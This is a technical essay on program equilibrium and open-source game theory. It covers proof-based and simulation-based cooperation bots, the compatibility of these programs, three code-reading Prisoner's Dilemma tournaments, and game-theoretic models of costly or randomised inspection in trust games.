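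Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements, and language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the proofs build on has to check only ten definitions. Critch had assumed that the proof system can verify its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. About 96,000 of the lines prove a much weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which Duclaux and colleagues showed is enough.

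They also corrected an error about punishment. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which seems to punish only exploiters. For a large enough *k*, the program defects against everyone, including an unconditional cooperator, with which Critch and colleagues had said it cooperates. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof that the program defects is enough to prove the statement it searches for. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The cooperative counterpart, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", does not have this flaw. No opponent can exploit it, and it cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC.

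### Why a failed search is hard to prove

DUPOC would have cooperated with CUPOD if it had found a proof that CUPOD's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such proofs can't always fit within the search's own limit of *k* characters. They imagine a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be false. So it finds none and defects, and no proof that it defects fits in *k* characters. If every failed search had a proof of failure that short, this one would too. That proof would show that the program defects, so the program would find it.

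For some pairs of programs, the outcome depends on how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no short contradiction, which is an unsolved problem in logic. This affects 9 of the 78 pairs in the Lean library. In one of them, DUPOC plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates unless it finds one. That program cooperates with DUPOC, but only because its search fails, so nobody knows whether DUPOC cooperates in return. A programmer who wants DUPOC to cooperate should make their own program's cooperation follow from a proof it finds or from a plain instruction.

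The same difficulty affects stricter punishers. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators. Critch and colleagues note that a population of such programs could drive out unconditional cooperators, which would make it harder for defectors to do well. The second proof often has to show that the opponent's own proof search fails, so Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use stronger axioms for it. A program that limits proof length can only use a larger limit instead, and whether two copies of this bounded PrudentBot cooperate depends on the same unsolved problem.

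Graduated punishment is another open problem. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, more tempting and more harmful than defecting. They want a program that first searches for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and takes the third action only if both searches fail. The second search depends on the failure of the first, and they could not see how to apply Löb's theorem to it.

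### Opponents that throw dice

DUPOC needs a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it always defects against a program that defects one time in a thousand. Critch and colleagues therefore describe a probabilistic version, PDUPOC, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*, and otherwise it defects. With *q* = 0.95, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or 0.90. If their random numbers are independent, that probability is *q*², or 0.9025. Proving that the copies cooperate doesn't require a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The ordinary bounded theorem applies because the statement "the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*" is either true or false.

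In the giving game, an opponent that defects with probability *d* gets 2.85 + *d* from PDUPOC if *d* is at most 0.05, and at most 1 otherwise. Its best option is to defect 5 percent of the time and get 2.90, which is what a copy gets, so two copies are in equilibrium. PDUPOC applies a threshold without drawing ninety samples. Like any threshold, it lets opponents defect up to the limit, and it treats an opponent that defects 6 percent of the time the same as one that always defects. The theorem does not cover proportional retaliation.

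Randomness in the opponent's moves is different from uncertainty about what its code does. A program that can't find a proof may still be 90 percent confident that its opponent will cooperate. Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, can handle this case. Suppose two programs always hold the same beliefs. Let P be "both cooperate", and let Q be "if the programs are 90 percent confident of P, then P". Each program cooperates if it is 90 percent confident of Q.

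1. P implies Q, so if the programs are confident of P, they are at least as confident of Q.
2. Confidence in Q makes both cooperate. So if they are confident of P, then P is true.
3. This last statement is Q, and it now has a proof, so the programs are confident of it.
4. Both therefore cooperate.

The argument requires only that the programs are certain of anything that has a proof, and at least as confident in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself. The proof of Löb's theorem also combines separate beliefs, which is a problem for uncertain programs because 90 percent confidence in each of two statements guarantees only 80 percent confidence in both. Levine suggests getting the confidence levels from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

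### Reflective oracles

NicerBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates as often as its opponent does, relies on a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that a program can ask whether another program cooperates with probability above some number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself cooperate with probability above one half, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

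By asking the oracle about several values of *p*, a program can find its opponent's probability of cooperating without sampling or searching for proofs. But no ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly, and when several outcomes are consistent, the oracle doesn't determine which one occurs. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if the oracle answers that the other cooperates with probability above 0.9. Both could always cooperate or both could always defect, and either outcome would agree with the oracle's answers. Two DUPOCs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, whereas NicerBot needs its small chance of unconditional cooperation to reach the same outcome.

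### Cost, exploitation and errors

For the choice between the two practical methods, the main differences are:

| | ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | DUPOC, large *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of an unconditional defector in the giving game | 1.15 | 1 |
| Defects against an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time | 4.75 percent of the time | always |
| Deters defection with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0 | no | yes |
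| Opponent whose code it can run but not analyse | copies its behaviour | defects |

The third row holds because a proof covers the opponent's actual move. An opponent either cooperates for certain and gets at most 3, or faces defection and gets at most 1. It can never get the payoff of 7 for defecting against a cooperator.

DUPOC's weakness is that trying all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues' code uses 100 printable characters, so there are 10^40 strings of only 20 characters. They reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. A program that tries the right proof first finishes in a fraction of a second, and they conjecture that DUPOC with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues still call the complete search computationally impractical, and worked out what their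 programs do without running them. The ε-grounded FairBot needs 19 nested simulations on average against its copy, and writing it requires no knowledge of logic.

Errors spread less between DUPOC programs than between ε-grounded FairBots. Suppose a hardware fault stops 1 percent of proof searches early, and the program then defects. The other program acts on a proof about the code, so the fault doesn't change its move, and each copy's expected payoff in the giving game is 2.98. The expected payoff is 2.72 for two ε-grounded FairBots that misread 1 percent of their simulations.

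But if the published code itself contains a 1 percent chance of defecting, then "my opponent cooperates" is false, so two DUPOCs always defect. A programmer could avoid this by demanding a proof of only 95 percent cooperation, though an opponent could then gain 0.04 by defecting 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. DUPOC's protection also depends on its proof checker, since an opponent that found a bug in the checker could get a false proof accepted.

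Many opponents are neural networks, which are easier to simulate than to prove things about. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does, so DUPOC could in principle prove a network's output by writing out every arithmetic step. That proof would be far longer than the simulation, and it would not help if the network were also reasoning about DUPOC. They name the gap between their small programs and large neural networks as a main obstacle, and expect methods for analysing networks' internal computations to help. Critch and colleagues are more hopeful that agents that don't use formal proofs could behave similarly. Such agents would have to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they require.

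Simulation is therefore the method a programmer can use now against opponents built on neural networks. Proofs suit short programs whose authors want others to analyse them, such as simple smart contracts. Proofs are worth the effort when being exploited even once would do serious damage, or when defecting is so profitable that simulation can't deter it.

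## Meeting a program that someone else wrote

An author can choose between proving and simulating only for their own program, and the other player's author may independently have solved the same problem another way. Even if each program cooperates with its own copies and leaves opponents nothing to gain by defecting, the two may punish each other when they meet. A program equilibrium is a property of a pair of programs, so it doesn't determine what happens when a program from one equilibrium meets a program from another.

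For example, suppose player 1 submits the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 and player 2 submits CliqueBot. The two programs' texts differ, so CliqueBot defects. The FairBot runs CliqueBot and copies the defection 95 percent of the time. In the giving game, player 1's expected payoff is 0.95 and player 2's is 1.15, though each program would have earned 3 against a copy of itself.

### Four programs that cooperate with one another

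In his 2022 note, Oesterheld asked whether programs that don't compare texts have the same problem. Besides CliqueBot, he considered the ε-grounded FairBot, DUPOC, PrudentBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") is the program from the last section that looks for a proof of that implication. CliqueBot is incompatible with all the others, but under mild conditions any two of the other four cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium.

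The pairing of the ε-grounded FairBot with DUPOC is the most surprising, because one program simulates and the other waits for a proof. The argument has five steps:

1. If there is a proof that the FairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC cooperates. This is what DUPOC's code does.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, then the FairBot cooperates too. It either grounds, and cooperates outright, or runs DUPOC and copies its cooperation.
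3. So if there is a proof that the FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. Peano Arithmetic can prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that the FairBot cooperates.
5. DUPOC finds this proof and cooperates, and so does the FairBot.

The FairBot's randomness adds little difficulty to the proof, which needs only two cases: either the first few random bits make the FairBot cooperate outright, or they don't and it copies DUPOC. The proof doesn't need to show that a chain of simulations ends, which would be harder.

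The argument works for any ε. The earlier limit of 2/3 matters only for deterring defection in the giving game. Oesterheld also lets DUPOC search without limit. If the search is limited to *k* characters, the argument requires a proof that fits within that limit. At ε = 0.05, the FairBot executes DUPOC's whole proof search in 95 percent of its runs, so an author who chose simulation to avoid proofs usually still has to run a proof search.

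CIMCIC and the FairBot cooperate because CIMCIC can prove "if CIMCIC cooperates, the FairBot cooperates" directly from the FairBot's code, without Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot is stricter, because it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against such an opponent only with probability 1 − ε, so the original PrudentBot would never cooperate with it. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the requirement to "defects with probability at least θ", and the two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate if θ is 0.95 but not if θ is 0.99, in which case both players' payoffs fall from 3 to about 1.

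This gives a programmer another reason to keep ε small, and a reason to be careful with forgiveness. A FairBot that retaliates with probability 0.4 still cooperates with DUPOC, because it never punishes cooperation. But at ε = 0.05, this FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only 38 percent of the time, so any PrudentBot with θ above 0.38 defects against it.

The same reasoning extends to CUPOD, which the note doesn't cover. CUPOD defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects. The ε-grounded FairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so no such proof exists. CUPOD therefore cooperates, and the FairBot copies it. The FairBot thus reaches mutual cooperation with both DUPOC and CUPOD, although DUPOC exploits CUPOD when those two play each other.

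Oesterheld calls his results reassuring, and for this game they are. But all four programs come from one small literature and aim at the same outcome, and none of them has a deadline. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for at most one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot is meant to cooperate with cooperators, but it can time out against an ε-grounded FairBot, whose chains of simulations have no fixed maximum length. It then defects against a program that would have cooperated.

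### What "robust" means

Writers on program equilibrium call a program robust if it responds to what the opponent's program does, not to how it is written. Oesterheld used the word in the title of his paper on the FairBot, but he told Filan that it describes an intuition, not a solution concept. Nash equilibrium is a solution concept, and so is trembling-hand equilibrium, which requires strategies to remain good when players occasionally make mistakes. When Oesterheld and his co-authors presented a poster on their later simulation paper at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that nobody had formalized robustness.

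Oesterheld explains this with the earlier example of the opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time. A harmless deviation shouldn't spoil the outcome, but it is unclear which deviations are harmless and how much punishment the others deserve.

"What the program does" is also hard to define, because two programs can express the same rule and behave differently. Filan pointed out that CliqueBot and Oesterheld's reworded version of it do this: each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other. A program that reacted only to behaviour could therefore treat them differently.

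Filan suggested that a recursive definition might need only one simple program as its base case. Cooper and colleagues used a similar rule, under which a program may run its opponents only against one another or against programs that obey the same rule. This separates simulation from text comparison, but it excludes DUPOC, a program that reads code and that most people in the field would call robust.

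*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) is a more recent attempt, in which strategies are short texts in ordinary English. Glass counts two strategies as equivalent if they act the same way toward each strategy in the pool and each strategy in the pool acts the same way toward both of them. A strategy is "extensional" if it never distinguishes between equivalent ones. Read literally, this definition makes every strategy in the pool extensional, because if any of them treats two strategies differently, those two are not equivalent.

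Comparing only the two strategies' behavior would fix this. The definition would then rule out a program that cooperates only with opponents whose code contains a password. It would still allow CliqueBot to defect against a reworded copy of itself, since the two act differently. A formal standard probably has to cover both a program's payoffs against unfamiliar opponents and which of their features it may use.

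### The program that always cooperates

FairBot and DUPOC both cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally. In the giving game they each get 3, but could have gotten 4 by defecting. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the opponent cooperates.

Oesterheld's example of an opponent that nobody designed is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and there is no reason to reward a rock. But someone who has thought about program games might submit an unconditional cooperator on purpose. Suppose an author picks a program's level at random before submitting it. The level 0 program always cooperates, level 1 cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with level 0, level 2 only with opponents that cooperate with level 1, and so on. Starting from level 0, the author stops at each level with probability ε, so level 0 has probability ε and level 1 has probability ε(1 − ε).

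An opponent that receives the level 0 program can see that it always cooperates. At ε = 0.05, a player whose program defects against it gains 1 with probability 0.05. But with probability 0.0475 the player faces level 1, which defects in return, and the player loses 3. The expected change is 0.05 − 0.14, a loss of about 0.09. The randomization spreads the FairBot's chain of simulations over a range of programs, so defecting against the harmless-looking one lowers the player's expected payoff.

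For an author who doesn't know which programs theirs will meet, exploiting unconditional cooperators is worthwhile only if they outnumber the programs that punish such exploitation by more than two to one. An exploiting program gains 1 when it meets an unconditional cooperator but loses 2 when it meets a punishing program, because mutual defection replaces mutual cooperation.

There are several ways to do it, and all of them make a program harder to cooperate with.

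- **Look for programs that ignore their input.** A FairBot could begin by checking whether the opponent's code ever uses the code it receives, and defect if not. Oesterheld regards this as a useful trick for tournaments but a hacky one. A broader check, which Filan discussed, would ask whether somebody plausibly designed the opponent strategically. He worried that different authors would write that check differently and one of them would get it wrong. If one FairBot misclassifies another, it defects, and the other copies the defection.
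- **Test against an unconditional defector.** PrudentBot does this by proof. Oesterheld's objection is that it answers the wrong question. An author wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if this program defected, and the opponent's behaviour towards some other program is only a rough guide to that.
- **Ask the right question directly.** Filan and Oesterheld discussed a program that first searches for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" and defects if it finds one.

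The last idea looks the most principled. Suppose that when the first search fails, the program continues like CIMCIC. It exploits unconditional cooperators and cooperates with its copy, because a proof that one copy could safely defect would make both defect, and the proven statement would then be false. But when it meets DUPOC, both programs defect, assuming that both search without limit and use the same sound axioms. If there were a proof that the new program cooperates, then "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" would have a proof too, since an implication with a false first half is true. The program would then defect, which contradicts the proof that it cooperates. So no proof of its cooperation exists for DUPOC to find. Both programs get 1 because one of them includes a search meant to gain an extra point against other opponents.

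Simulation has a different difficulty. A program can run its opponent against a defector, but the opponent receives the defector's code and can detect that it is not facing the real player. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a related program, a tester that runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and cooperates if the opponent does. A short program defeats the tester by calling whatever program it faces with no opponent as input. An unconditional cooperator still returns "cooperate", so the short program cooperates with it. The tester crashes without an opponent to test, so the short program defects against it. The tester still cooperates, because the short program cooperated in the test.

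Authors may also disagree about whether unconditional cooperators deserve protection. In Glass's game, one player at a time either splits a sum of money with the other or takes all of it, and a language model reads both players' texts and decides what the first player's text implies. One of Glass's nine strategies takes from unconditional sharers, on the grounds that they subsidize takers. Another treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. Both share with their own copies, but they take from each other. The strategy that came first in the tournament avoids the dispute by sharing with whoever would share with it, and the strategy that takes from sharers came second. The ranking could easily change in another pool, since it comes from only nine texts that Glass wrote or selected.

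### Two honest ideas of a fair deal

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes compatibility look easier than it is, because the four compatible programs are all designed to reach the same outcome. Even the giving game has other equilibrium outcomes, such as one in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only half the time.

Two authors can disagree about what is fair even if neither is greedy. Suppose that in the giving game, player 2's gift is worth 4 to player 1, while player 1's gift is still worth 3 to player 2. Keeping the gift is worth 1 to either player. If both always cooperate, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 3. Player 1's author considers this fair because both players do the same thing. Player 2's author thinks both should get the same amount. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates 80 percent of the time, player 1 gets 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and player 2 gets 3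 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2.

Suppose each program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates at least as often as its author thinks fair. If it finds one, it does its own part, and otherwise it defects. Löb's theorem leads to a deal whenever each side offers at least what the other demands. Player 1 always offers full cooperation, so only player 2's part is in dispute:

| | Player 2 offers 100 percent | Player 2 offers 80 percent |
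|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 100 percent** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 demands 80 percent** | 4, 3 | 3.2, 3.2 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are both equilibria, and each author has written a program that belongs to one of them. When the two programs belong to different equilibria, both players get 1, so Player 2's author has lost 2 by trying to gain 0.2.

The ε-grounded FairBot does no better here. If player 1 submits it, player 2's program finds no proof that player 1 always cooperates, because the FairBot would copy some of player 2's defections. So player 2's program defects, and the FairBot retaliates.

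If player 2's offer is fixed, player 1 never gains by demanding 100 percent instead of 80. The stricter demand is useful only because player 2's author may see it coming. That author does better to offer 80 percent only if more than ten out of eleven opponents would accept it, since 3.2 times that share plus 1 times the rest must exceed 3. A modest number of strict programs is therefore enough to keep offers at 100 percent, but every meeting between a strict program and an 80 percent offer costs both sides more than 2. (Programs that give way by degrees can reduce this loss, and they come up again in connection with threats.)

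### Three tournaments

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong submitted 21 programs to a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. The programs were written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each played one round against every other, with the opponent's source code as input and ten seconds to answer. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored the opponent's code and played randomly. The winner was biased towards defecting.

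This result is weaker evidence about reading code than it seems. Three entries were identical unconditional cooperators, and they scored 24, 26 and 28, so luck alone could change a program's score by four points. When one participant later ran the tournament another hundred times, the original winner came third on average, behind two programs that had nearly always defected in the original tournament.

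The first of these used the deadline against programs that simulate their opponents. It cooperated with the unconditional cooperators, and against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice exceeded the ten-second limit and got nothing, instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. The runner-up benefited from clumsy text checks. For example, one opponent cooperated with it because the runner-up's code contained the word "quine", the term for a program that prints its own text. Another entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran code. The results page lists such cases but gives no total from which to calculate a failure rate.

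That last entry's author had also considered defecting against unconditional cooperators but dropped the idea, expecting other programs to punish it. The author later thought dropping it had been a mistake, because the pool contained three unconditional cooperators.

Eleven programs entered a second LessWrong tournament in 2014, in which programs could run one another but not read each other's code. Each match lasted 100 rounds. The organizer ran the tournament 1,000 times, eliminating the weaker half of the field at each stage, and 963 of the runs ended in a tie between the same three programs. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and otherwise defected. The longest entry, at almost 500 lines, was eliminated in the first stage of every run and always defected against a copy of itself.

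The tournament Filan took part in came later, on the prediction-market site Manifold. *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* limited programs to 240 characters of JavaScript and one second per answer, and matches lasted 1 to 100 rounds. Programs could read and run their opponents' code. They scored 2 points per round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator.

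The winner simulated its opponent's next move, and then the two moves after that, assuming that the winner itself defected twice. If the simulated opponent cooperated first and then retaliated both times, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It scored 85 points, while every program would have scored 84 if all had always cooperated. Tit for tat scored 66, the unconditional defector 57 and the unconditional cooperator 42, the lowest score.

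The winning author didn't use the organizer's simulation function, because opponents could detect it by its name and behave differently when simulated. In Oesterheld's model, a simulated program can't detect the simulation, but on Manifold it could, unless the simulating program's author took precautions.

Scores in these contests overstate the value of exploitation, because only the ranking mattered. Lowering a rival's score was worth as much as raising one's own, which is never true in the giving game. One Manifold participant submitted three programs to help the entry they expected to win, and bet on it. The winner says their program would have come first without that help. The pools were also full of simple or broken programs, which are the ones worth exploiting. Oesterheld guessed that about 30 percent of the entries in such a tournament do nothing useful.

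Sixty-two programs entered the contest on Manifold. The organizer removed eight before the start, most for modifying variables outside their own code, and twelve more during play. Most of the twelve had syntax errors, but three failed only when they met a particular opponent. Two of these returned something other than a legal move, and the third failed while simulating another program. Running the three programs against copies of themselves would not have revealed these faults.

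## When inspecting the opponent is costly or incomplete

The programs in these tournaments could read or run their opponents for free. Outside a tournament, a player may have to pay an engineer to study the other side's software, and the other side may reveal only part of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines whether inspection still makes cooperation possible when it lowers the inspecting player's payoff. Only one player can inspect in this model, whereas the recursive machine shows both players the same simulation.

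### A trust game with a fee

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* has a convenient example. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, with which it can make a profit of $40,000. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split the profit equally, or defect and keep her money. She can also walk out. For $2,000 she can inspect the robot first. Suppose the inspection reveals the exact action the robot will take, even if the robot chooses at random. This is pure-strategy simulation. Alice then trusts a robot that will cooperate and walks out on one that will defect, so inspecting adds a third row to the game (payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first):

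| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Inspect, then decide** | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

Without the third row, a trusted robot earns Bob more by defecting, so Alice walks out and both get 0. With it, suppose the robot defects with probability *d*, and Alice inspects with probability *s* and otherwise trusts blindly. Alice expects 20 − 120*d* from blind trust and 18 − 20*d* from inspecting, which are equal at *d* = 0.02. Bob gets 20 if his robot cooperates and 100(1 − *s*) on average if it defects, which are equal at *s* = 0.8. At these probabilities, neither Alice nor Bob can gain by changing strategy, and Alice expects 17.6 and Bob 20.

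Bob's robot has to defect 2 percent of the time. If it always cooperated, inspecting it would never change Alice's decision, so she would save the fee and trust the robot. Bob would then do better with a robot that defects. When the robot defects 2 percent of the time, inspecting it saves Alice a loss of 100 one time in fifty, which on average is worth exactly the 2 that it costs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever a player inspects sometimes but not always, the information is worth exactly its price.

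The same equations give the outcome at other prices:

| Cost of inspection | How often the robot defects | How often Alice inspects | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 80% | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 17% or more | never | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the cost of inspection makes the robot more honest but doesn't make Alice inspect more often, because she only has to inspect often enough to offset Bob's temptation to cheat, which doesn't change. Bob's payoff also stays the same as long as inspection costs no more than about 16.7. Above that, inspection is never worth its cost, and trust disappears.

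Bob could try to eliminate the remaining defection by paying Alice slightly more than the inspection costs. She would then always inspect, and his robot would always cooperate. But *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* points out that Alice could inspect carelessly and keep the rest of the money.

Inspection also doesn't rule out the old outcome. If Bob's robot defects at least 90 percent of the time, inspecting costs Alice more than she can expect to earn from it, so she walks out without inspecting, and Bob has no reason to change his robot.

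### When the ability to inspect does harm

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the cost of inspection is low enough, inspection creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle. The result covers games in which both players would gain if the inspected player could bind itself to one action, except for some games with ties in the payoffs. It can fail in other games.

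In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, inspection can help only the inspector. Suppose Bob picks a number from 1 to 10, and Alice wins 1 from him if she guesses it and pays him 1 otherwise. Without inspection she loses 0.8 on average. If she can predict his number for a small fee, she wins almost 1 every time.

Inspection can also hurt the player who has it, even when it is free and optional. In the following game, player 1 picks a row and can inspect player 2:

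| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does. Without inspection, player 1 therefore plays Down and gets 2. But if player 2 expects inspection, it can act as the first mover and play Right, knowing that player 1 will see this and answer with Up. Player 2 then gets 2 instead of 1, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

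In another of their examples, both players are worse off when one can easily predict the other. Two partners can run a business that earns each of them 100. Player 2 keeps its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Player 1 can try to guess the password, which brings it 200 if it succeeds and a jail sentence worth −999 if it fails. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess will almost certainly fail, and the partnership works. But if player 1 can easily predict which password player 2 will choose, it will steal the money. Player 2 foresees this and refuses the partnership, so neither earns the 100.

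In some games, the best inspection cost is above zero but low enough that players still inspect. For example, suppose a joint venture is unfair to player 1 if player 1 never inspects and unfair to player 2 if player 1 always inspects, and either player can stay out. Then the venture goes ahead only if the cost leads player 1 to inspect some of the time.

Determining whether inspection will help is computationally hard for games in general. But Kovařík and colleagues show that in a game without coincidental ties in the payoffs, a computer can find every equilibrium under cheap inspection in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. In most small games, someone could therefore check the effects of inspection before introducing it.

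### A robot that keeps its dice to itself

In the trust game, inspecting the robot revealed how its random choice would turn out, which is pure-strategy simulation. If the robot instead drew its random numbers from a physical device after the inspection, Alice could learn only its probabilities, which is mixed-strategy simulation. In rock-paper-scissors against a robot that picks each move a third of the time, a player always wins with pure-strategy simulation but gains nothing from mixed-strategy simulation.

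In the trust game, mixed-strategy simulation destroys the cooperation that pure-strategy simulation made possible:

1. Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. Bob considers a robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time. An inspecting Alice would still trust it, since she expects 18.8 from doing so, and Bob would earn 20.8 instead of 20.
2. The same reasoning applies at 98 percent, and so on. At 85 percent, trusting the robot earns Alice 2, which just covers the inspection.
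3. Bob can go lower still. Once Alice has inspected, she has already spent the fee, so she trusts any robot that doesn't lose her money on average. The lowest rate is 100/120, or 83.3 percent, and at that rate Bob expects 33.3.
4. Alice foresees this. Inspecting now costs her 2 and leads to a trade worth nothing to her, so she never inspects.
5. Without inspection the game is the original one, and she walks out.

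Bob's shading is completely visible in this case. Alice would see the 83.3 percent, but by then she has no reason to act on it.

Some of the trade returns if Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by registering her business where taxes are higher but theft is harder. With partial trust, Alice and Bob each get 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell partial trust from full trust.

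Bob now has less room to lower the robot's probability of cooperating. If that probability is *x*, Alice expects 120*x* − 100 from full trust and 35*x* − 25 from partial trust. These are equal at *x* = 75/85, or 88.2 percent, where both are worth about 5.9 to her. If Bob sets *x* any lower and Alice inspects, she switches to partial trust, and his payoff falls from 29.4 to about 11.8.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2 percent robot 92 percent of the time and an unconditional defector 8 percent of the time. The 8 percent makes inspection worth its price, because a defector costs a partially trusting Alice 25, and 8 percent of 25 is 2. Alice inspects about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts partially. The three versions compare as follows:

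| What Alice can do for a fee of 2 | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the robot's action | 17.6 | 20 |
| Learn only its probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Learn only its probabilities, with partial trust available | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Partial trust rescues the deal, but Bob keeps most of the gain.

### What holds beyond the trust game

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves both results as theorems. The negative one covers games in which the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, and never picks a response when another would be better for both players. In these games, letting Alice learn the robot's probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. The robot can respond to all but one of Alice's moves as harshly as the rules allow, and make the remaining move just barely worthwhile for her. She then earns no more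 than she could guarantee herself without inspecting, so she doesn't inspect. The trust game is one of these games because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it. Partial trust helped because the robot couldn't see how much she trusted it.

The positive theorem covers games with several levels of trust. At higher levels, both players gain more if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses more if it defects. Inspection helps both players if Bob gains enough from full trust and some lower level gives Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. In the example, Alice risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust and 100 to gain 20 with full trust.

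Inspection can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer different projects but must choose the same one before a trust game begins. Without inspection, both stay out. If Alice can inspect Bob's robot, it usually picks her favourite project but sometimes his, which gives her a reason to inspect it.

Cooperation is sometimes easier when inspection doesn't reveal the outcome of the opponent's random choice. In the password example, player 1 could learn only that player 2 picks a password at random, which wouldn't help a thief. In some games, mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players and pure-strategy simulation doesn't, so neither kind of inspection is better in general.

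Deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium better than every equilibrium available without it is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every game would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. This is true whether "better" refers to both players' payoffs, either player's payoff, their total, or the payoff of whoever is worse off.

### Punishing beyond the point of indifference

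In all these models, Alice does whatever is best for her once she has seen the result. Kovařík and colleagues assume this to rule out threats that she would not want to carry out. She therefore does not punish any robot that cooperates at least 83.3 percent of the time, so Bob can lower his robot's cooperation rate to exactly that level.

A program whose author fixed its punishments in advance has no such gap. Suppose Alice submits a program that inspects the robot's probabilities and walks out with a probability that depends on what it finds. A robot that defects with probability *d* earns Bob 20 + 80*d* whenever the program trusts it. To make defection unprofitable, the program must walk out with a probability of at least

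80*d*/(20 + 80*d*) = 4*d*/(1 + 4*d*).

That is about 4 percent for a robot that defects one time in a hundred, 40 percent for the 83.3 percent robot, and 80 percent for an unconditional defector. If the program walks out slightly more often than this, Bob does best with a robot that always cooperates, and Alice gets 18 after paying the fee. She can raise her payoff to 18.4 by skipping a fifth of the inspections, if her program punishes more often in the rest.

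This works only if Bob can read Alice's program and knows that she will run it. Otherwise, she would stop paying the fee once his robot always cooperated, and he would know that. Bob may also have to pay to read her program. Finally, the program has to walk away from some robots that would have earned her money, and she could use the same power to demand more than a fair split.

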